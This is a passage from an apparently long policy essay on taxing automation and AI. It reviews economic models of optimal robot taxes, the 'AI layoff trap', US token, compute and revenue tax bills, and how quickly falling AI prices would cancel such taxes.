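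The fullest evaluation is a chapter Braun wrote with four colleagues in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026). After the cut, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year relative to the same industries in Japan. That is a surprisingly large response to a change worth 2% of a robot's price, so something else probably contributed. A second statistical method also showed a large drop, but that result could be due to chance.

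On average, the companies that lost part of the credit had no statistically significant change in employment. Braun then split them by age and size, as a rough guide to how easily they could raise money. Headcount rose by about 4% at the older and larger companies, but their total spending on staff did not rise significantly, which suggests that they mostly hired lower-paid workers. The younger and smaller companies cut their investment and did not hire extra workers. An earlier version of the study, by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, reported higher employment at the affected companies as a whole, so the finding may be fragile. Most companies never claimed the credit, though, which would make any effect on those that did harder to detect.

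Braun also summarizes a study by Kang, Lee and Quach, which found that employment rose by about 3.8% at companies with yearly revenue of roughly $40 million to $150 million, while earnings per worker fell.

The American and Korean results seem to conflict, since cheaper equipment added jobs in the United States, while more expensive equipment may have added some in Korea. The most likely explanation is that bonus depreciation applied to almost all equipment, much of which needs an operator, while the Korean credit was specifically for automation. Research published by the Bank of Korea supports this explanation. Employment growth was about 2% lower at Korean companies that adopted robots than at those that didn't, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. In both countries, though, the tax changes seem to have affected how many people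 companies hired more than how well they paid them.

### From factory equipment to AI

A factory that buys a second press needs someone to run it, so growth creates jobs. If AI does the whole of a customer service job, a company that takes twice as many calls needs more AI but hardly any more people. Growth, which produced most of the new jobs in the American study, would then produce very few. AI that does only part of a job could still lead companies to hire as they grow. The Bank of Korea research found that AI created some jobs, but it was published in 2024, when AI could replace far fewer whole jobs than it can now.

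Most companies rent AI rather than buy it, and they deduct the bill as an ordinary expense in the same year, just as they deduct wages. Depreciation rules affect these companies only through the prices that AI providers charge, and servers are only one of a provider's costs. Ending immediate write-offs would therefore do little to raise the price of AI. The larger tax difference is the payroll and income tax on a person's wages. A government that wants its tax system to favor neither people nor AI would have to tax work less or find a way to tax the use of AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible, easy to move across borders and built into many other services.

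### Who would gain bargaining power

A neutral tax helps most when a worker and a machine cost about the same. In the example, taxing the machine's return at the same rate as wages raised the machine's cost by only 7%. If the machine's price falls by half, it will cost about $28,400 a year at current rates and $30,400 under the neutral tax, so an employee who costs $60,000 will lose almost all her leverage in either case.

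The main beneficiaries would be people whose jobs a machine can do for only slightly less money. Acemoglu and colleagues think most jobs at risk from automation pay middle incomes, so many of these people would be middle earners. People who operate machines could lose if higher taxes on equipment led their employers to buy less of it. Lower taxes on work would avoid that risk and help a much wider group, including people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten.

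Either way of making taxes neutral between workers and machines could give workers more leverage over their employers. But it would also reduce the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work, so workers could lose some of the leverage they have over governments as taxpayers. Irwin and colleagues recognize this danger and want legislators to pass robot taxes before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens.

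Faivre and Cen note that the US Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. This makes a neutral tax easier to enact but easier to undo. Congress has passed at least six laws since 2002 that made write-offs for equipment more generous. In South Korea, a 2025 opinion piece in The Korea Times has already called for a 10% investment credit for companies of every size, more than any company got before the 2018 cut.

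## When economists find that automation should be taxed

A neutral tax system would stop favoring machines over people. Taxing machines more heavily than a neutral system would is harder to justify, because a famous economic theorem implies that governments shouldn't tax machines at all. Several economists have since found exceptions, though the tax rates they calculate are usually only a few percent.

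### The case for leaving machines untaxed

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax intermediate goods, which are goods, such as robots, that businesses use to make other goods. Suppose a robot tax leads a bakery to keep mixing dough by hand when a machine would do it for less. The country gets the same bread but uses more labor to make it. The government could instead let the bakery buy the machine, tax bread or the incomes of people who gained, and give some of the money to the dough mixers. Economists call this principle production efficiency, meaning that the government should first let businesses produce as much as possible and only then redistribute.

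The proof needs strong assumptions. The government must be able to tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate, so it could tax a machinist less than a bookkeeper who earns the same. It must also tax away any pure profits. Markets must otherwise work well, meaning that people can borrow against their future earnings and businesses pay for any harm they cause others.

Machinists and bookkeepers face the same income tax, but this justifies a robot tax only if the robot tax would change workers' relative wages. It can do so when robots replace some workers and make others more productive.

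Suppose a machinist earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $80. The government wants to support people who earn only $800 a week, which takes the machinist 40 hours. But the engineer could work 10 hours, earn the same $800 and collect the same support. The government sees people's incomes but not their hourly wages, so it has to keep the support low enough that engineers don't cut their hours to get it. If a robot tax raises the machinist's wage to $21 and lowers the engineer's to $78, the engineer needs almost 11 hours to match what the machinist earns in a week, so the government can be slightly more generous.

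### A temporary tax for workers who can't retrain

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) calculates the best tax on robots for the United States. Its model divides workers into those with routine jobs, which robots can do, and those with non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. People choose between the two before they start work and can't switch later. The best tax is 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. Existing US taxes on equipment already amounted to about 1.8% of a robot's price after the 2017 tax reform.

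The tax ends because the people it protects retire. Workers who chose routine jobs before 2018 cannot switch to other work, so helping them does not affect anyone's choice of career. Younger people can still choose, and generous support for routine workers would give young people less reason to learn other skills. The government therefore helps them more by encouraging them to train for non-routine work than by supporting routine wages.

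The benefits are small overall, equivalent to raising everyone's consumption by 0.21%. But older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, and non-routine workers already in the labor force lose about as much.

Rebelo and colleagues also tried a scenario in which robots get cheaper as quickly as computers did between 1995 and 2015. By the second decade, non-routine workers earn 2.8 times as much per hour as routine workers, yet the best robot tax is only 0.2%. Routine workers would be working so few hours by then that raising their hourly wage would hardly help them, and it would be cheaper to give them money.

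This conclusion depends on young people having safe jobs to train for. In the long run of the model, robots do all the routine work and everyone has a non-routine job. If AI takes over non-routine jobs too, young people will be no better able than older workers to avoid automation, and the reason for ending the tax will be much weaker. In a version of the model where workers' skills no longer respond to taxes, the best tax is higher and takes far longer to approach zero. But that version still includes jobs that robots can't do, so it doesn't cover AI that can do nearly everything.

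The plan also has an unusual commitment problem. When the government is due to drop the tax as promised, it could still help older routine workers by keeping it. Young people who expect the government to keep the tax may not retrain. This reasoning assumes that the government will still care about routine workers, which Drago and Laine doubt.

### Robots and the gap between high and low wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate the tax without assuming which jobs robots can do. They need to know only how robots change the distribution of wages. In simplified form, the best tax rate is

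*t* = *T* × *E* × *R* × *G*

added up across all wage levels. *T* is the income tax on an extra dollar of earnings, *E* is how strongly people's working hours respond to what they can earn, *R* is earnings divided by the country's spending on robots, and *G* is how much 1% more robots widens the gap between neighboring wage levels.

When robots widen wage gaps, the government has to redistribute more to keep low earners' living standards from falling behind. High earners respond by working less and paying less tax. Companies that buy robots don't bear this cost, so a robot tax charges them for it.

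Costinot and Werning based their estimates of the best robot tax partly on research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on industrial robots in US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and low earners lost more than high earners. Costinot and Werning's main estimate of the best tax was 4.28%, and their highest was 6.42%. The published version of their study gives a range of 1% to 3.7%, according to the MIT news article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). In that article, Werning says people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

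A government that couldn't change its income tax might want a much higher robot tax. In one simulation, a government that cared only about its poorest citizens would set the robot tax at about 126%. But it would do far more good by reforming the income tax.

The formula depends only on relative wage gaps between workers, an important limitation for anyone worried about AI. If AI cut everyone's wages by half, *G* and the tax would both be zero. If AI mostly replaced well-paid professionals, the gaps would shrink and the formula would produce a subsidy for AI. Costinot and Werning also assume that competition leaves the makers of robots with no profits, so even a collapse in labor's share of income, with the money going to the owners of AI companies, doesn't count as a reason for the tax.

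The recommendation in Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* changed between versions. In the 2023 version, governments should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. Routine workers often earn more than cleaners or care workers, whose jobs are harder to automate. Cheaper robots narrow that gap, so a subsidy can make sense even though it widens the gap between routine workers and professionals. In the 2018 version, the best tax for the United States was positive but became negligible as robots got cheaper. In both versions, a robot tax does little good. In the 2023 version, adjusting the income tax achieves most of the possible benefit, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

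### Displaced workers who can't borrow

All these calculations assume that the government wants to reduce inequality. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) make a case for taxing automation even if the government does not have that goal.

Suppose a machine replaces a bookkeeper, who needs three years to retrain and find a job that pays as well. If she could borrow against her future salary, she could spread the loss over the rest of her career. Most banks won't lend to an unemployed person on those terms, so she has to cut her spending sharply and immediately. Her former employer decides when to automate by comparing the machine's cost with its future savings, and ignores how badly she needs the money now. When many employers do this, automation happens too fast. A tax would slow it, so that fewer people lose their income when they can't borrow.

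Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy would improve welfare by 4%, about twenty times the gain Rebelo and colleagues found, though the two models measure different things. Slowing automation helps even when the government provides generous social insurance. The tax would again be temporary, because it protects people only while they move to other work, and it would do much less for workers with no other work to move to.

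### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies together automate so much that they reduce their own profits. Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to companies other than their former employer. Each company therefore ignores most of the lost sales its layoffs cause when it decides how much to automate.

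In an example with seven identical companies that sell the same product, a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves 0.7. A laid-off worker replaces 0.3 of her lost wage through a new job or benefits, which leaves her 0.7 poorer. She would have spent half of that on the seven companies' products, so together they lose 0.35 in sales. The company that laid her off loses only a seventh of this, or 0.05.

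Some tasks are harder to automate than others. In the example, the extra cost of getting AI to do a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. A company keeps automating until this cost uses up what it gains, which is 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. So it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35% of tasks. In general, the two shares are

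*a* = (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* and *a* = (*s* − *l*)/*k*

where *s* is the saving per task, *l* the lost sales per task, *N* the number of companies and *k* how quickly tasks get harder to automate.

At 35%, automation raises each company's profit by about 0.061 per task position. At 65%, the gain is only 0.016, so competition eliminates nearly three-quarters of the potential gain. Workers' total income falls by about 25% in the first case and 46% in the second.

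A company that held back would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would also give up its own savings from automation. A tax of 0.30 per automated task solves the problem by charging each company for the sales its rivals lose. Each company then gains 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35 from automating the easiest task, and stops automating at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others.

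Better AI makes the trap worse in this model. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each company has a further reason to automate, because it hopes to take customers from its rivals. But they all expand at once, so none of them wins customers from the others.

### What other policies do in the layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only an automation tax fully corrects the problem. Their formulas give the following results for the seven companies:

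| Policy | Tasks companies automate | Tasks that would maximize joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive a fifth of profits | 64.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Agreement among four of the companies | 50% at those four, 65% at the others | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles the income laid-off workers replace | 67% | 50% |
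| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it adds the same amount to a company's sales however many people the company lays off. It therefore gives the company no reason to lay off fewer. It could even make the problem slightly worse if higher sales attracted new companies, because each company would then bear a smaller share of the sales lost to layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply this conclusion only to a basic income for everyone. Payments that go only to displaced workers would reduce the loss of sales.

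A profit tax fails for a different reason. If the government takes 30% of profits, the level of automation that earned a company the most before tax still earns it the most after tax.

Giving workers shares in their company helps a little, because the workers spend some of the profits on the seven companies' products. But most of that spending goes to rivals. A company that gave its workers a dollar of profit would get back only about 7 cents in sales, so no company would do this voluntarily.

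Retraining narrows the gap even though companies automate slightly more than before. Automation does less harm because displaced workers find better-paid work.

The claim that only a tax will work is too strong. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that workers can't bargain for enough severance pay to replace all the lost spending. But their formula implies that a severance payment of 0.30 for each automated task would reduce automation to about 37%, almost as low as the tax would. The money would also go directly to the people who lost their jobs. A law could require this payment even if workers couldn't win it through bargaining.

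### Where the missing money goes

The trap depends on money leaving the seven companies' market and not coming back. Workers spend half their income there, while owners spend nothing.

Suppose the seven companies run call centers, whose employees spend very little of their pay on call-center services. If that share is 2% instead of half, the trap almost disappears. The companies automate 69.8% of tasks when 68.6% would be best for them, and the right tax is about 0.01.

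If the market represents the whole economy, workers might well spend half their income or more there. But then owners must spend their money there too, unless they save it or spend it abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that if owners also spend half their profits in the market, companies automate 61% of tasks, still far more than the ideal 35%.

Even this version leaves out some spending. The companies pay AI providers for the AI and other people to install it, and those payments are also income. If everyone who received the money spent half of it in the market, as workers do, total sales wouldn't fall and there would be no trap. So the size of the problem depends on how much less of each dollar the people who gain from AI spend than the people who lose their jobs. Rich people do tend to save a larger share of their income, but the difference is smaller than the one between spending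 half and spending nothing.

The model also counts lower prices as a pure loss, even though companies produce as much as before and customers get the same goods for less when spending falls. It leaves out central banks, which could cut interest rates to encourage spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a model of a single market understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in many others. They have a point, especially if layoffs come faster than people can find new jobs. But the owners' spending also reaches other industries, so it isn't clear that a fuller model would show a larger problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that if only one country taxed automation, the tax might drive automation abroad.

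They describe the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis that has already begun. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs, since cheaper production normally raises profits. US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so layoffs on that scale haven't happened. The tax of 0.30 therefore illustrates how the mechanism works and is not an estimate of the right rate.

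### Summers's and Seamans's objections

Bill Gates called for a robot tax in 2017 and drew a lot of criticism. He renewed the proposal in August 2026 and extended it to the use of AI models, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens* (Pringle, 2026), which also describes two of the earlier objections.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said that a robot tax risked being "protectionism against progress". The comparison is fair, because a robot tax, like a tariff, gives up some output to protect particular workers. Costinot and Werning use the same formula for both, and found that the effect of Chinese imports on US inequality justified a tariff of only around 0.1%. The best robot tax is larger because the US spends far less on robots than on Chinese imports, so each dollar spent on robots has a bigger effect on wages. But Summers's objection doesn't apply as well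 to the arguments about borrowing and lost customers, because slowing automation doesn't sacrifice progress if companies are automating faster than is good for the economy.

Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, argued that a robot tax would discourage investment, slow growth and, where robots complement workers, reduce hiring and wage growth. Evidence from American factories supports the point about hiring but is less informative about AI that does a whole job. Seamans explicitly based his objection on the data available in 2017. As for growth, the calculations by Rebelo and colleagues and by Costinot and Werning already account for the output lost to a robot tax, and they still support a small one.

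Gates replies that the critics overlook the value of work to people and society, and that rapid innovation will make "a little inefficiency" acceptable. He accepts that the tax is inefficient but argues that it is still worthwhile.

Gates also wants the tax to replace the income taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. Rebelo and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because, in their model, automation raises total output and total tax revenue. Revenue rises only if the government taxes the people who receive the extra income, and the United States taxes the returns on machines lightly.

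A more practical objection is that tax officials can't easily tell which software has replaced a worker. Faivre and Cen note that an AI system has no salary to tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, and point out that even a badly measured tax would remove much of the harm. But a company that cuts staff might have automated their work, lost a customer or moved the jobs abroad, and it would have good reason to give whichever explanation is taxed least.

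### Taxing the people who gain from AI

Another option is to leave AI untaxed and tax the workers who gain most from it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into those who compete with AI, such as translators, those who help build it, such as machine-learning engineers, and those who do neither, such as nurses. As AI improves, translators' wages fall, nurses' wages grow as fast as the economy, and engineers' wages grow faster. The government can tax the engineers and compensate the translators so that everyone ends up better off than before AI.

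How the tax rate should change over time depends on the government's goal. If it only wants translators to live as well as they did before AI, the rate rises at first but later falls, because the engineers become so rich that a small share of their income is enough to compensate the translators. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Where one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits are too small at first to cover the full compensation but eventually become large enough.

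Jackson and Kanik can recommend this because they assume that people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them. Rebelo and colleagues, like Costinot and Werning, assume that people work less when taxed more, as the engineer does when she cuts back to 10 hours, and this is the reason they recommend a robot tax at all. Estimates suggest that most people do change their hours in response to taxes, but only modestly, which is one reason the best robot tax is small.

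The proposal would protect translators' incomes but not their bargaining power, since their wages would still fall as the price of AI fell. It also relies on people being needed to build AI. If AI systems did most of that work, the gains would go to the systems' owners, and the government would have to tax the owners instead.

### Why an efficient tax may preserve little leverage

The worker competing with AI that costs $20 an hour could demand about $23, counting the cost of switching. A 5.1% tax, the highest rate in the main calculation by Rebelo and colleagues, would raise the AI's price by about $1, so she could demand about $24. The tax would hardly help her get $30.

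The tax in the layoff trap is much larger but still leaves many workers exposed. It raises the cost of AI from 0.3 to 0.6 of a worker's cost. For a worker who earns $30 an hour, that is an increase from $9 to $18, so companies still automate the easiest 35% of tasks. The tax gives leverage to workers whose tasks are moderately hard to automate. They keep their jobs because the tax and the cost of installing AI together exceed what the AI would save.

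*Should we tax robots* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that a robot tax could do more for workers than a wage subsidy. Employers can keep part of a subsidy by cutting the wages they pay. If employers can easily do without robots, a robot tax makes them compete for workers, which may raise pay. As with a neutral tax, this is most likely when a robot and a worker cost about the same.

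A tax meant to preserve bargaining power would have to rise as AI gets cheaper. Ignoring switching costs, making AI as expensive as a $30 worker takes a 50% tax if the AI costs $20, a 200% tax if it costs $10, and a 500% tax if it costs $5. The efficient tax tends to fall instead. It drops to zero in Rebelo and colleagues' model, and in Costinot and Werning's model it falls as machines improve, because each additional machine widens wage gaps less.

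These economists' analysis is sound for the question they ask, which is how to give people the most consumption and leisure, assuming the government will keep sharing the gains fairly. If automation also weakens people's influence over that government, each company that automates does further harm to everyone else, and the efficient tax should be higher. None of these models includes that harm, so they can't be used to calculate how much higher the tax should be.

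## Taxes on AI tokens, computing power and AI revenue

In 2026 several members of the US Congress proposed taxes on AI. The most detailed proposal starts at 2% or 3%, close to the optimal robot tax rates in economists' models. Its sponsors want to make AI companies pay for new jobs for the people AI displaces, not to fine-tune the distribution of wages.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, AI companies and employers who automate, among others. Each tax requires the government to measure something, and companies will try to reduce whatever it measures.

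### What the government would measure

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are typically words or parts of words, and AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. A token tax would add a percentage to that bill. At the 10% rate that Irwin and colleagues use as an illustration, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged.

A company taxed on tokens could report fewer than it processed. It controls the software that divides text into tokens, so it can make the same sentence count as fewer tokens, and its models use tokens for hidden reasoning that outsiders can't check. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep independent counts. Where that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the one they report.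 As a last resort, auditors would inspect the models directly. For now, only inspection is possible, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two methods.

Much of this is unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. Business customers deduct their AI spending from their profits, so tax officials can compare the payments customers report with the revenue the AI company reports. The token count matters when the tax is a fixed amount per token, or when a company uses its own AI and there is no bill.

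A tax on computing power would be based on the number of calculations chips perform, or on a proxy such as electricity use. Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit. But if engineers halve the calculations a model needs to code a website, the tax on that work also halves, even though the model replaces as much human work as before. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI. Rep. Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill to charge large data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). If a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws one kilowatt, including cooling, the tax would add 1 cent an hour, or 0.5%, to the rent.

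A revenue tax takes a share of AI companies' sales instead of taxing tokens or servers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a tax of 3% on the revenue from the use of AI models. A company that builds AI into its office software could try to lower its tax by claiming that customers are mostly paying for the software. A company that replaces its own staff with its own model would owe no tax on that use because it involves no sale.

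Employers can avoid both token and revenue taxes by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone copy, and running it on their own servers. To find these employers, Irwin and colleagues suggest researching an international registry of advanced chips. That would be a lot of surveillance to enforce a 2% tax. A robot tax would charge these employers directly, but only if officials could tell which software had replaced a worker.

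### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced H.R. 10044 with two colleagues on August 6, 2026. It would charge companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would owe the larger of two amounts:

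*tax* = max(2% × *V*, 3% × *R*)

where *V* is the market value of the tokens its models process and *R* is its revenue from AI services, plus some dealings with affiliated companies.

A company with $50 billion in AI revenue would owe 3% of it, or $1.5 billion. If its tokens were also worth $50 billion, the token calculation would give only $1 billion, so the revenue figure would apply. The token calculation would apply once the tokens were worth more than $75 billion. If the company also processed $40 billion worth of tokens for free users and its own engineers, the total would be $90 billion and the tax $1.8 billion. The bill could therefore tax some internal use that a pure revenue tax misses, but someone would have to price tokens that nobody buys. Casar's office also describes the token measure more narrowly in its press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*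 (2026), as the value of the tokens that companies sell. On that reading, internal use would not be taxed.

Casar (2026) originally wanted to base the tax on tokens and computing power, according to *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, a May op-ed. The bill uses revenue instead of computing power. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar says taxing the higher figure is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

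For open-weight models, the employer pays if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. This closes a loophole but brings back the problem of proving why a company cut jobs.

The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to local governments, nonprofits and others to create jobs in areas such as childcare and housing. If each job cost $75,000 a year, $1.5 billion would pay for 20,000 jobs. Employing 1.7 million people, about one percentage point of US unemployment, would cost about $128 billion a year. A 3% tax would raise that much only if annual AI revenue exceeded $4 trillion.

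The rates would therefore have to climb steeply in a crisis, and the bill does raise them as unemployment rises. The starting rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is at or below 5%. U-4 counts the officially unemployed and people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. Like the official rate, it doesn't count people who keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, so AI could weaken workers' bargaining power without triggering a higher tax.

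Companies would owe the tax on AI that makes workers more productive as well as on AI that replaces them. Sales of AI that makes workers more productive could grow quickly while unemployment stayed low. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, is therefore only partly right when she argues in the press release that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses prove wrong.

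The House referred the bill to two committees, according to the official record (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026), and PRIA lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Gates's proposal and those in the Senate

| Proposal | What it would tax | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue, whichever gives more | Introduced August 2026 |
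| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Electricity used by data centers | Introduced August 2026 |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of AI data centers | Draft white paper, August 2026, with bill language due that fall |
| Sen. Brian Schatz | AI companies' revenue | Planned bill, February 2026 |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | Energy used by data centers | Op-ed, May 2026 |
| Bill Gates | AI tokens and robots | Essay, August 2026 |

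Gates wants the tax to slow the replacement of workers "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. According to Pringle, he also wants to spare purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. That would be hard to do with a token tax, because a model uses the same kind of tokens whether it replaces a paid tutor or teaches a child whose parents couldn't afford one.

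Schatz planned a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" to fund retraining and living stipends, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Because a company couldn't subtract the tax from its taxable profit, each dollar of tax would cost it the full dollar, rather than the 79 cents that a dollar of deductible tax costs a profitable company at the 21% corporate rate.

Senator Ron Wyden would tax AI data centers and end their existing tax breaks, including the immediate write-off for equipment. The tax would cover the largest operators and companies that pay heavily to use data centers. If the owner of a data center in orbit claimed that it was outside the United States, American customers would have to withhold tax from what they paid to use it, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

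Warren made her proposal in *Time*, alongside a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. States have moved faster than Congress, and Virginia's legislature has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

Many tax experts would rather not tax AI separately. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Leddy, expect an AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to ease the national debt problem. They prefer to tax income from capital more heavily in general. The Tax Foundation also wants to tax the profits AI generates. Casar replies that employers may lay people off long before AI companies report a profit.

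The experts are probably right about revenue. But, as in the layoff trap, a tax on profits does little to change an employer's choice between a worker and AI. Only a tax on AI use can raise the maximum wage a worker can demand, and at these rates it would raise it only slightly. If AI costs $20 an hour and the provider passes on all of a 3% tax, the price rises to $20.60. A worker who could demand $23 an hour before the tax could then demand $23.60. The tax would offset about a fifth of the cost difference created by the 15.3% payroll tax on wages.

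### How quickly falling prices cancel the tax

Even those 60 cents may not last. The research group Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. If the price falls by a factor of *k* each year, it cancels a tax at rate *t* after

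*years* = ln(1 + *t*) / ln(*k*)

For a 2% tax and a 13-fold fall, this is 0.0198/2.565, or about 0.008 years. The price of AI including the tax would be back where it started in three days. Prices fall more slowly for levels of performance that AI reached two years earlier, by about 4.7-fold a year, but this buys little extra time:

| Tax rate | Time to cancel it at 13-fold a year | At 4.7-fold a year |
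|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 5 days |
| 3% | 4 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 22 days |
| 100% | 3.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 500% | 8.4 months | 13.9 months |

If prices fall at the faster pace, AI that costs $20 an hour today would cost $1.54 an hour in a year. Keeping it as expensive as a $30-an-hour worker would then take a tax of 1,850%.

The cost of passing a test is only a rough guide to the cost of replacing a worker, though, and Roodman and Bye warn that it is also an imperfect proxy for AI's market cost. Studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimate that the cost falls anywhere from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Some of the decline may come from AI companies selling at a loss, which they can't do forever.

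A more important problem is that replacing a worker takes more than a model. Suppose that of the $20 an hour, only $5 pays for AI and $15 pays for people who check its work and fix its mistakes. After a 13-fold fall in the price of AI, the AI part costs 38 cents and the total is $15.38. The total has fallen by 23%, compared with 92% if AI were the whole cost. The need for human checking then protects the worker's wage far better than a token tax would, since even a 100% tax would add only 38 cents an hour.

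High test scores also don't mean that a model can do a job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If AI can't yet do a worker's job, it can't replace her at any price. Once a model can do the job, its price may fall below her wage within months, and a tax of a few percent would delay that by days.

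A fixed charge per token would keep more of its effect than a percentage tax as token prices fall. Suppose the AI uses 2 million tokens an hour at $10 per million. A charge of $5 per million would raise its cost from $20 to $30 an hour. A year later, after a 13-fold fall in token prices, the AI would cost $1.54 an hour plus the same $10 tax, or $11.54.

The writer Dave Friedman sees this as a flaw. Responding to Mark Cuban's proposal for a federal charge per token, he argued that falling prices would soon make a fixed charge either confiscatory or trivial, depending on whether the government adjusted it. But someone who wants to protect workers' leverage would want the charge to eventually far exceed the price of AI. Friedman's other objection is harder to answer. AI companies decide what counts as a token, so they could pack more text into each one. If a better model did the same work with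 a tenth of the tokens, $10 of tax would fall to $1.

### From taxing work to taxing consumption and capital

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood are more concerned with how governments will pay for themselves as wages shrink. Irwin and colleagues summarize their analysis, which includes a formula for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of GDP:

*maximum* = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

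Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, taxes on work could raise at most 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and at most 9.5% when capital receives 90%.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend a two-stage change in what governments tax. In the first stage, labor's share of income falls sharply, but people still do most of the consuming. A consumption tax reaches their spending whether the money came from wages, dividends or benefits, and unlike a tax on capital, it doesn't discourage saving and investment. In the second stage, AI systems replace human labor entirely and consume much of what the economy produces. People's spending is then too small a tax base, so the government has to decide how much of the AI capital to take. Irwin and colleagues expect this stage only in the most extreme forecasts.

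A token tax can be part of the first stage if it applies only to final consumption. Someone who pays for an AI tutor would owe it, but a business that uses AI to make something else would not. This follows the principle that governments shouldn't tax the things businesses use in production. But an employer who replaces a bookkeeper with AI would also owe no token tax, so the bookkeeper would gain no leverage. Irwin and colleagues endorse exempting business use, although this undercuts their other aim, removing the tax advantage that employers get from replacing people. H.R. 10044 has no general exemption for sales to businesses. Economists would consider that a flaw, but it is the only reason the bill's tax could help workers bargain.

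Taxing consumption would keep citizens paying taxes but give them little to withhold. Suppose the government pays a woman $2,000 a month and collects $300 in tax when she spends it. It could get the same result by paying her $1,700. She could refuse to spend the money, but that would hurt her far more than the government.

### When foreign companies own the AI

Most countries will buy much of their AI from American or Chinese companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country in that position, with Britain as the main example. It tracks payments between households, businesses, the government and the rest of the world. In the simulation, as AI takes over work, British businesses pay its foreign owner license fees worth about an eighth of everything the country produces. The owner can use the money to buy British assets, and foreigners eventually hold about 70%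 of the country's capital.

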